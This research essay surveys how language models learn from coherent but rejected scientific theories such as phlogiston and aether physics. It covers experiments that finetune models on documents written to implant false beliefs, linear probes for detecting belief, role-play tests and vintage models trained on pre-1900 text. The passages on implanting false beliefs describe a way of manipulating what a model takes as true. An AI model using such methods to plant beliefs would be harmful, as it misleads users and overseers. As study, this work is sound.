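# What language models learn when trained on coherent but empirically rejected scientific frameworks

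## Rejected frameworks and the three things a model might do with them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a vast collection of human writing well. That collection includes a good deal of science that is no longer accepted, such as Earth-centred astronomy and chemistry that attributed fire to a hidden substance in the fuel. These theories are false, but their claims support one another, and capable people reasoned with them for generations.

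What a model learns from text based on rejected frameworks has become a practical question because researchers now write training documents to change what a model treats as true. Most of their experiments implant a single false claim, and only a few use a whole historical theory. Much of the evidence about theories therefore comes from experiments with smaller falsehoods, which models may learn differently.

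### The case of phlogiston

Around 1700, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl gave an influential account of burning. In his theory, anything combustible contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it when it burns. Wood is therefore ash plus phlogiston. The theory also held that a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and leaves a powdery residue, the calx, which chemists now call an oxide. It explained rusting as a slower version of the same process.

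The theory explained a lot with this one idea. A candle under a glass goes out because the air can take up only so much phlogiston. Growing plants draw phlogiston back out of the air, which is why wood burns. Charcoal is made from wood, so it should be rich in phlogiston too, and chemists could turn a calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal. The University of Waterloo's *2019 International Year of the Periodic Table* lists this success among Stahl's arguments.

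If a metal loses phlogiston when it turns into calx, the calx should weigh less than the metal did, but it weighs more. Antoine Lavoisier, who weighed the gases as well as the solids in the 1770s, explained the gain. The Science History Institute's *Antoine Laurent Lavoisier* describes his explanation that oxygen from the air combines with the lead or tin and adds its mass. Some defenders of phlogiston replied that it had negative weight, or that it buoyed metals up as corks buoy up a fishing net. These changes reconciled the theory with the measurements but made it more and more complicated, and by the end of the century few chemists still held it.

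A *framework* is a connected set of claims that explain one another and yield predictions. Phlogiston theory is coherent because someone who knows its principles can work out what it implies for a metal that no textbook mentions. Scientists rejected it because some of its predictions turned out to be false and a rival theory made correct ones in those cases.

An isolated false fact has far fewer connections to other claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted claims such as "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane", which a person could accept while changing almost nothing else they believe. The boundary between a fact and a framework is not sharp, though. Another of their claims was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in reality it weakens with the square), and anyone who accepted it would have to decide whether the Earth's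 year changes length or something else keeps it the same. For each claim, the researchers therefore wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it holds, with background and consequences, and generated their training documents from that description. These descriptions contain more connected claims than a bare fact does, but many fewer than eighteenth-century chemistry.

Errors also differ in whether a reader could predict them. An error is *coherent* if a reader who has worked out the rule behind it can predict the next falsehood from the question, and *random* if there is no rule to work out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built mathematics texts in which every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the mistakes are random, and in another a single false rule produces the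 mistake in every problem of a given type. Krestnikov altered encyclopedia paragraphs in a similar way, either swapping each name for a random one of the same kind or changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Phlogiston theory's errors are coherent, and unlike a false rule for multiplication, the theory also explains why its answers should be so.

Fiction can be as coherent as a scientific theory, but a novelist does not claim that the school of magic exists, whereas Stahl did claim that metals contain phlogiston. Human readers recognize this difference from the cover, genre and tone. It is less clear that training gives such signals the same weight. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, and the notice weakened the training's effect only for the most implausible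 claims. When they instead trained on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend, the model did not go on treating the claim as true once they removed the instruction. Labels and instructions to pretend evidently have different effects in training, even if a human reader would take either to mean that the content is false.

### What the training formula rewards

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model predict each token from those before it. The quantity they try to make small is the loss:

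**loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)**

The sum runs over every token in the training text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, a textbook sentence might begin "On being heated, the metal parts with its" and continue with "phlogiston", which we treat as one token for simplicity. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.01, the loss on it is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total, so it makes the model more likely to predict "phlogiston" here, in the same way that it makes the model more likely to predict "oxygen" in a modern textbook.

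Nothing in this calculation checks the sentence against a metal. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in the objective refers to the world. The formula rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. A model can get those perfectly right and still give high probability to a false statement, because such a text would contain it.

Truth can still matter indirectly, because knowing facts helps a model predict what people wrote about them. According to *PretrainRL* (2026), the prediction objective makes a model learn many facts, along with the biases of a corpus that mentions some facts far more often than others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure produces errors. A coherent false theory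 is especially hard to distinguish from fact because it lacks the inconsistencies that might reveal it as false.

Suppose that half the passages on burning in a corpus come from Stahl's followers and half from modern chemists. A model that cannot tell the two apart does best by giving "phlogiston" and "oxygen" a probability of one half each, and the formula then gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whichever word appears. If the model can identify the source from spelling, vocabulary or a date on the title page, it can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours keeping the two chemistries separate wherever the text contains such clues.

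Brette argues in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* that scientific writing is full of theories that contradict their predecessors, so a model trained on it will confidently give one answer or its opposite depending on the prompt, and that no increase in size can fix this. The dependence on prompts follows from the arithmetic above. The claim about size is more doubtful, because modern books also describe how Lavoisier's chemistry replaced Stahl's, and a model has to capture which theory replaced which to predict those books well.

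Training usually comes in stages. *Pretraining* is the first and longest, in which developers start from random parameters and minimize the loss over a very broad corpus. *Finetuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original parameters, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to the large matrix as a correction. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to implant their false facts.

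The training stage affects which behaviors the loss penalizes. If the finetuning texts are all about phlogiston, a model can start talking about phlogiston everywhere without raising its loss, because the texts include no modern passages that it would predict badly. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages partly for this reason.

### Three outcomes for one imagined model

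Consider as a hypothetical example a model pretrained on the modern web and then finetuned on phlogiston textbooks from the early eighteenth century. The example assumes that the textbooks teach the simple version of the theory, in which phlogiston has ordinary weight, because this keeps the predictions definite.

*Compartmentalization* means that the model uses the framework only in some contexts and answers correctly elsewhere. One can test for this by asking "What does iron lose or gain when it rusts?" twice, once in plain modern English and once inside a letter in the style of 1720. The model has compartmentalized the old chemistry if it answers the plain question by saying that iron gains oxygen and the letter by saying that iron loses its phlogiston, and both answers are needed to show this.

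*Generalization* means drawing consequences of the framework that the training text did not state. Magnesium makes a good test because no chemist isolated the metal until 1808, so the textbooks cannot discuss it. A tester could ask, "I burn 2.43 grams of magnesium and collect all the ash. What does the ash weigh?" The correct answer is about 4.03 grams. If the model gave a weight below 2.43 grams and explained that the phlogiston had escaped, it would be generalizing, since it must have applied a principle from the books to a metal that is not in them. The word "phlogiston" in the answer would be weaker evidence, because a model could adopt the theory's vocabulary and way of explaining things but still report 4.03 grams, without accepting what the theory implies about weight.

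*Leakage* is a change in knowledge or behaviour that the framework does not imply. For example, a model might say before finetuning that Neptune is the planet farthest from the Sun, but after finetuning on phlogiston theory say that it is Saturn, the outermost planet known before 1781. This counts as leakage here because the answer cannot be derived from the theory's claims about burning, although one could also describe it as another sort of generalization, from old books to an old view of everything.

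Leakage can also be less orderly. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in health-care policy. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had models complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", replacing e with the names of real and invented things. Models finetuned on documents about a single false fact distinguished the real things from the invented ones less well than the original model did.

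One model can show all three outcomes. The imagined model might work out a lighter ash for magnesium in the letter of 1720, give the correct 4.03 grams in a modern laboratory report, and name Saturn in both. The lighter ash would show generalization, the correct weight would show that the model had kept this generalization in a compartment, and Saturn in the modern report would be a leak. Slocum and colleagues saw part of this pattern in a real model after implanting a false law of gravity. The model used the inverse cube when it solved physics problems, and the false law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a passage that stated the law, the model could identify it as false. The compartments in that case depended on the task instead of the style of the prose, so a tester who tried only one kind of task would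 have missed them.

### Belief and the objection from role-play

A model can be said to believe a claim to the extent that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Philosophers have long defended similar behavioural definitions of belief for people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. If a model that believed in phlogiston had to order transport for a refinery's calx, it would plan for a lighter load than the metal that went into the furnace. This definition leaves open whether the model has any experience of believing. It also allows for degrees of belief, and researchers have developed ways to measure these as belief depth.

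Describing a model as having beliefs is useful only if its answers to different questions are related. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on medical screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social-science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its outputs and used it to predict the rest. This number accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the predicted outputs for highly capable models, and much less for weaker ones. The results show that a hidden "belief" can be a useful summary of what a capable model will do, although the cases concerned uncertain yes-or-no matters and not scientific theories.

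The serious objection is that consistent output may be role-play. An actor who has studied the part of Stahl can answer every question about combustion as Stahl would, including those about magnesium, without believing phlogiston theory. Language models take on roles very readily. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that they tend to treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play along. Generalization alone therefore cannot show whether a model is role-playing, since a good actor would also generalize.

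On the behavioural definition, role-play is a special case of compartmentalization in which the cue is a character or an instruction, so researchers can test the objection. They can remove every cue to the role and set a task in which the framework matters but nobody mentions it, such as the order for the refinery. They can also give the model a reason to stop acting. Slocum and colleagues compared a model only told to pretend with one finetuned on documents. Both endorsed the false claims under direct questioning. When told to scrutinize their reasoning, the pretending model endorsed the claims much less often, while the finetuned model mostly kept endorsing them.

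In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the objection directly with 15 historical characters, ten of them real people and five typical figures of their eras. They used claims that the character would have accepted but that are false today, such as that the luminiferous aether carries light waves. After finetuning on 300 answers in character, the open model Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. But when the researchers had it assert an outdated claim and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained the claim in only 14 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for statements that were true both then and now. It reasoned from the outdated claims in about a third of follow-up questions. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so a breakdown in the role-play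 does not fully explain the low figure.

A more thorough method of character training gave a different result. It trains the model first on a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's descriptions of itself. Models trained this way defended the outdated claims 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. Two models can therefore speak in the same historical voice but differ greatly in how much they rely on what they say.

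Behaviour is weak evidence of belief once a model has been trained to produce that behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on false facts stated in its prompt without mentioning where the facts came from. After that training, the model's silence about the source was no longer a sign that it believed the facts, so they also searched its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for traces of words such as "false" and "wrong".

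The most common tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements using the model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues set a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Ordinary finetuning on a character raised the outdated claims by only 0.05 on this scale, and the more thorough method raised them by about 0.12. The behavioural results ranked the two methods in the same order.

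Probes also have weaknesses. They may respond to how plausible or familiar a statement sounds, and an outdated scientific claim sounds more plausible than an arbitrary falsehood. Slocum and colleagues also found that standard probes classed many false claims as true when the claims were only supplied in a prompt, even though the model gave them up under pressure. Probe results are most convincing when they agree with how the model behaves when challenged. For the characters, the two agreed weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2 across statements between a claim's probe score and how readily the model defended it.

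## Mathematics text in which a false rule is applied consistently

The models that played historical characters had already learned modern science, so their answers reflected both their earlier training and the new training. Krestnikov avoided this mixture by starting from random parameters. The main experiments trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on mathematics solutions, half of which were wrong. If such a model favours correct solutions, the preference must come from the text and the training process, because the model has had no other training.

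Each of the main corpora contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution to each. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A solution with a random error might get the subtraction wrong and give 2x + 11. The coherent false rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, which gives 2x + 5 as the answer.

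### Measuring a preference for correct answers

The usual test compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when a problem can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a corpus solves every problem twice, once correctly and once with one of two errors chosen by coin toss. A model that cannot predict the toss, and only reproduces how often each kind of answer occurs, gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.25 to each error. The correct answer is then twice as probable as either error, even though correct and incorrect answers have the same total probability. With ten equally likely errors, it would be ten times as probable as any one of them.

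Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem:

**share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false answer)]**

In the example with two errors, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A model that copies frequencies scores 50 per cent however many errors are possible, so only a higher score indicates a preference for correct answers.

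Whether an effect appears can depend on the measure used. In one experiment with a model of 3.5 million parameters, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule for each problem type with two and picked one at random for each problem. The correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47 to 79 per cent, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent.

### Random errors against a coherent rule

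At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiment, the model gave correct answers slightly more probability than random errors (a 59.0 per cent share) and about the same probability as answers that followed a coherent false rule (48.8 per cent).

The coherent result is expected from the training formula. A model that minimized its loss perfectly would score 50 per cent on both corpora, because a correct solution follows each problem exactly half the time. The nine extra points against random errors must therefore come from how a real network learns in limited training. This advantage is modest, although the correct answer won 87.4 per cent of pairwise comparisons on the same problems, a figure that overstates the excess above chance about fourfold.

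The coherent score falls just below 50 per cent mainly because the false rule often gives shorter answers (2x + 5 rather than 2x + 15), and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among answers of equal length, the share was 49.3 per cent.

Smaller models scored below chance even against random errors, with 44.1 per cent at 26 million parameters and 18.6 per cent at 3.5 million, partly because they are bad at mathematics. In a related test, a model of the smallest size trained only on correct solutions still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers. This makes a preference for correct answers hard to establish in small models. A second corpus, in which each text contained either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave almost the same result at 86 million parameters, with 59.4 per cent against random errors and 50.1 per cent against coherent ones.

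Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to 500 test problems and checked the answers with algebra software. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and those trained with a coherent rule answered 35.5 per cent. The gap was widest in factoring, at 70.4 against 38.3 per cent. The difference in accuracy matters to anyone who uses the models, but it does not measure a preference for truth. The models always wrote the most probable next character, and a correct answer can be the most probable simply because random errors divide their probability among many alternatives.

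When coherent errors outnumber correct solutions, the models usually give the false answer more probability than the correct one. A model with 3.5 million parameters did so in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the training solutions used the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent used it. Pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong answer per problem. A model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would favour the false answer in every pair, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, so these percentages do not mean that the model exaggerated the majority.

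Random errors have to outnumber correct solutions by much more. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent, but the models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1 per cent.

The test on encyclopedia paragraphs replaced names either at random or by one fixed scheme. It extends only the result for consistent errors to ordinary prose. On paragraphs that the models had not seen, the original version won between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent of comparisons with the consistently altered one. The original won about 70 per cent of comparisons with randomly altered paragraphs, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, each with many possible substitutes, so a model that only copied frequencies would have picked the original nearly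 every time.

### Why compression does not explain the result

Krestnikov's starting point was that prediction is a form of compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text compactly, using −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the stored text. Correct mathematics is compact because a few rules generate all the answers. Random errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorize each one, but a coherent false rule can be as compact as the true one. If models favour the more compact system, they should prefer correct answers to random errors but not to coherent ones.

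This account also implies that false rules with longer descriptions should do worse. Krestnikov tested this with rules that multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an amount from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. When models with 86 million parameters were tested on the correct answer against only the wrong answer in the corpus, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 per cent with the shortest table to 71.8 per cent with the longest, as the compression account predicts. Against all the wrong answers the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. The models had not fully learned the longer tables and spread probability over several entries, so a comparison with only one entry overstated the preference for the correct answer. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that this preference grows with the length of the false system's description. Compression still motivates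 the work and appears in its title, but the experiments do not establish that it causes the preference.

The rule with the shortest table, a single entry, is the one exception to the finding about coherent rules. It adds the same amount to the first product in every problem. Although the rule is perfectly consistent and allows only one wrong answer, about as long as the correct one, the correct answer still held 55.6 per cent of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov notes that the rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but offers no explanation backed by measurements. Perhaps a false rule is harder to learn when the mathematics around it is correct.

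A further experiment varied how hard the wrong answers were for a model to predict. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the conditions differed in how one was selected. In the easiest condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry from a ten-entry table was added to the correct product. If the entry for 4 were +5, for example, the answer given for 14 × 3 would be 47. Harder conditions combined the last digits of two or three numbers. Another condition used a fixed formula involving all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned. Krestnikov ran these tests on larger models of a newer design, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, and scored them on problems absent from their training text.

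| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula that the models did not learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not run |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not run |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one false rule, with a single possible wrong answer | 49.9% | 49.3% |

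The formula that the models never learned had the same effect on them as random errors, even though a person who knew the formula could predict every error. The effect of a false rule therefore depends on whether the model can learn it, and a false theory may be coherent to its readers but still too difficult for a given model to learn.

The scores of about 43 per cent do not establish that the models preferred false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still received 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table would select. The overall share was low because the models also put probability on other wrong answers, so they may have been less sure of their arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned the underlying mathematics equally well in each condition.

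### The reply from prior knowledge

A model trained from scratch has learned nothing else that a false rule could conflict with. A pretrained model has learned about the same subjects from many other texts, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) bases a more optimistic argument on this. The paper studies methods that improve a language model's answers without anyone supplying correct ones, such as having the model debate a copy of itself. According to the paper, these methods search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers that fit together best.

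They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a given model:

**coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | question n, all earlier questions and answers)**

In one example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5 per cent put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Overall, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 per cent, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. Mayonnaise on both is still the more coherent pair of answers, with a score of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74 against log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51, because each choice makes the other more likely.

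One objection is that such a search could settle on a conspiracy theory or another coherent falsehood. Qiu and colleagues reply that the probabilities come from a pretrained model, and that most coherent falsehoods contradict what it learned in pretraining, which lowers their score from the start. They add that models with stronger reasoning will detect subtler conflicts. On this view, phlogiston theory is a coherent account of burning but conflicts with what a modern model has learned about oxygen, atomic weights and industrial chemistry.

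The size of this penalty depends on how the model handles context. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-thousand probability that one of Stahl's followers wrote a set of answers. The penalty for choosing phlogiston is then log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the model knows the theory well, it can infer the author's outlook from the first few answers, and the rest may be as predictable as those of a modern chemist. The total penalty for a hundred consistent answers would then be little larger than the penalty for the first few. The true theory would still score highest, but training on a modest number of phlogiston texts might reverse such a small difference. Prior knowledge protects a model better when the questions keep reaching topics where the old theory conflicts with the rest of what the model knows.

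Qiu and colleagues support their general approach with a theorem that defines accuracy as agreement with the source that generated the data. This definition limits what the theorem can show about false theories. If the source were a library of phlogiston textbooks, Stahl's answers would count as accurate. According to the theorem, prior knowledge gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy when it closely matches the source. Qiu and colleagues stress that a guaranteed minimum does not prove their method better in typical cases, and they leave open whether prior knowledge is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

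In their most relevant experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to some groups of about five related mathematics problems and, as instructed, "incorrect but convincing" solutions to others. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group raised one another's probability. This supports the idea that falsehoods can be detected because they fit together badly. However, the researchers did not ask GPT-5 to derive its errors from one false rule, so the experiment is closer to Krestnikov's random errors than to his coherent ones.

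Some of Krestnikov's smaller experiments come closer to testing the reply. In one, the problems with coherent errors also contained checks that drew on another area of mathematics. With these checks, models with 3.5 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 70.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 47.2 per cent without them. For models with 86 million parameters, the figures were 60.5 and 51.4 per cent. Conflict with other knowledge may well have made the models favour correct solutions more often, although Krestnikov used only pairwise comparisons, which can exaggerate such an effect.

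Neither work takes a pretrained model that knows a subject well and trains it on a false but coherent theory of that subject. Krestnikov's models have no established knowledge that could conflict with the false rules, which change a single operation without explaining anything. Qiu and colleagues use pretrained models but do not train them on a false theory. Their argument implies that a false framework will meet more resistance the more it conflicts with what the model already knows, but measuring that resistance would require training a knowledgeable model on such a framework.

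### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The share shows which answers a model assigns higher probability, but not whether the model has learned the principles of the theory behind them. A study of planetary motion suggests that a model can give a theory's answers without having learned its principles. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits around a sun. The data came from 10 million solar systems and consisted only of sequences of positions, with no text. On new solar systems, the model's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

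Newton's laws generated all of these orbits, so a model that had learned them should be able to work out the gravitational force on a planet after seeing a few examples. Vafa and colleagues finetuned the model to predict forces in our own solar system, giving it the correct value at 1 per cent of the positions, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then finetuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a mass but leaves out distance. The same program found the correct law in all five samples when it was given the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

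Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model instead learns only enough to predict what comes next. Vafa and colleagues took models that predicted legal moves almost perfectly and finetuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. A model trained on phlogiston textbooks could similarly learn what they say about lead, tin and charcoal and predict their sentences very well, without learning a general principle it could apply to magnesium.

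The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' pretraining data, so learning a law from text did not ensure that they would use it when the prompt didn't name it.

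The failure on orbits is not a fixed limit of transformers. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals lie next to each other. The model learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

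Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stabilize the predictions. The models then learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Johannes Kepler similarly described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. With only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

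Models trained on the same kind of data thus learned two different accounts of planetary motion, and those with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which can show that a model's activations contain a quantity but not that the model would use it on a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested this more directly with finetuning.

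## Models trained only on physics from before 1900 or 1931

Text on the web includes accounts of how physics later developed. To study what a model learns from older physics alone, researchers have begun training models from random parameters using only text published before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these *vintage models* in *Introducing talkie* and credit the term to the researcher Owain Evans. Krestnikov's small transformers were also trained from random parameters, but vintage models learn from real books, which present theories with their explanations and evidence.

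Telling a modern model to forget later physics is a poor substitute for training a model only on older physics. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. Hiding the names of theories does not always prevent a model from recognising them either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a modern model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the light-carrying aether. The model chose correctly in 87 per cent of trials when it could see the names, and did about as well as chance when it could not. But it still scored 100 per cent on relativity with the names hidden, because the expression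 (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identified the theory.

### The proposal to rediscover relativity

According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of general intelligence. The test is to train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

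The cutoff year strongly affects how hard it would be for a model to discover general relativity. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, so a model trained on everything published by then would start with most of the ideas it needed. A model with a 1900 cutoff would also have to discover special relativity, which would require giving up much of the physics it had learned.

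Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried this harder version in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, filtered to keep out later knowledge, and then continued training it on 290 million tokens of old physics texts. One version was trained on its physics texts five times, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

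A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so Hla finetuned it on questions and answers to make it respond to a user. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern language models wrote those answers freely. Hla then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The card for an intermediate version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes the task as explaining why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Modern models also helped grade the physics answers.

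A model can learn physics from rewards as well as from text. If it makes hundreds of guesses about light, and a judge who knows about photons rewards the guesses closest to the modern account, the model will drift towards twentieth-century physics without having read any. Its answers after this last stage of training are therefore weaker evidence of what it learned from the old books than its answers from earlier stages.

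### Classical concepts and the accelerating elevator

Hla found that the model favoured classical concepts over the correct ones, seemingly more strongly after training on the physics texts. The training formula predicts a shift in this direction, since training on sentences about waves in the aether makes similar sentences more probable. The preference alone does not show whether the model had learned a theory or only a vocabulary. Determining that requires looking at how it handled problems the old books did not discuss.

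张 reports that the model failed in most cases and tended to imitate the phrasing of historical texts, but occasionally gave an interesting answer. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, for example, it proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This sounds close to the light quantum Einstein introduced in 1905, but the model may have borrowed the phrase from writing about X-rays, which George Stokes explained in the 1890s as a succession of independent pulses in the aether.

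Its answer to Einstein's elevator problem is more revealing. In the problem, a closed elevator accelerates upwards through empty space, and a beam of light enters horizontally from one side. The elevator rises while the light crosses, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower than where it entered. In an elevator three metres wide that accelerates at the rate of a falling stone on Earth, the difference is less than the width of a proton. Einstein supposed that nobody inside could distinguish this situation from standing still in a gravitational field. If so, gravity must bend light too.

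The model answered that gravity pulls on the medium that carries light. A nineteenth-century physicist might have reasoned from there that light is a wave in the aether, and that a moving medium carries its waves along, as wind does with sound. If gravity pulls the aether down, the beam goes down with it. This reasoning reaches Einstein's conclusion that gravity bends light, but through a mechanism from the older theory. On this reading, the model generalized by applying a principle from aether physics to a problem that Einstein posed only after 1900.

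The mechanism explains only part of the problem. In empty space, no gravity pulls on the aether, and the beam lands low only because the elevator has moved. Someone reasoning from the aether would need two separate causes for effects that Einstein treated as one, and would have to explain why the effects are always the same size.

There are also reasons to suspect imitation. Newton's *Opticks* had already asked whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays, so the idea was in print two centuries before the model's cutoff. Books about light and gravity constantly mention the aether, and a model can combine such phrases without deriving one from another. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) explains the scattered remarks about a moving Earth from a small model trained on pre-Copernican text this way. Nineteenth-century physicists also commonly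 treated the aether as weightless, so a model that had learned their theory well should have been less likely to say that gravity pulls on it.

Follow-up questions could help decide between the two readings. A tester might ask whether the beam would still land low in an elevator far from any star, or what would happen if the elevator dragged the aether along with it. A model that only recombined phrases would probably not answer a dozen such variations consistently.

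Hla also had doubts about the grading, which apply especially to the successes. A judge familiar with relativity can read Einstein's idea into a vague sentence that a reader in 1890 would have understood differently.

The failures are also hard to interpret because a weak model could fail to find relativity whether or not training had biased it towards the aether. When Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models a multiple-choice test of school science, Hla's model scored 23.9 per cent before instruction tuning, about what guessing would achieve.

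For the same reason, its failure is hardly relevant to the broader argument in Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy holds that language models could work out the consequences of Einstein's axioms but are structurally incapable of inventing them, because observations were too scarce for anyone to infer the axioms from data. Other researchers see more originality in recent systems. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. 张 cites Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who regards the refutation as real conceptual progress, although it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

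### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released a much larger vintage model, talkie, in April 2026. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

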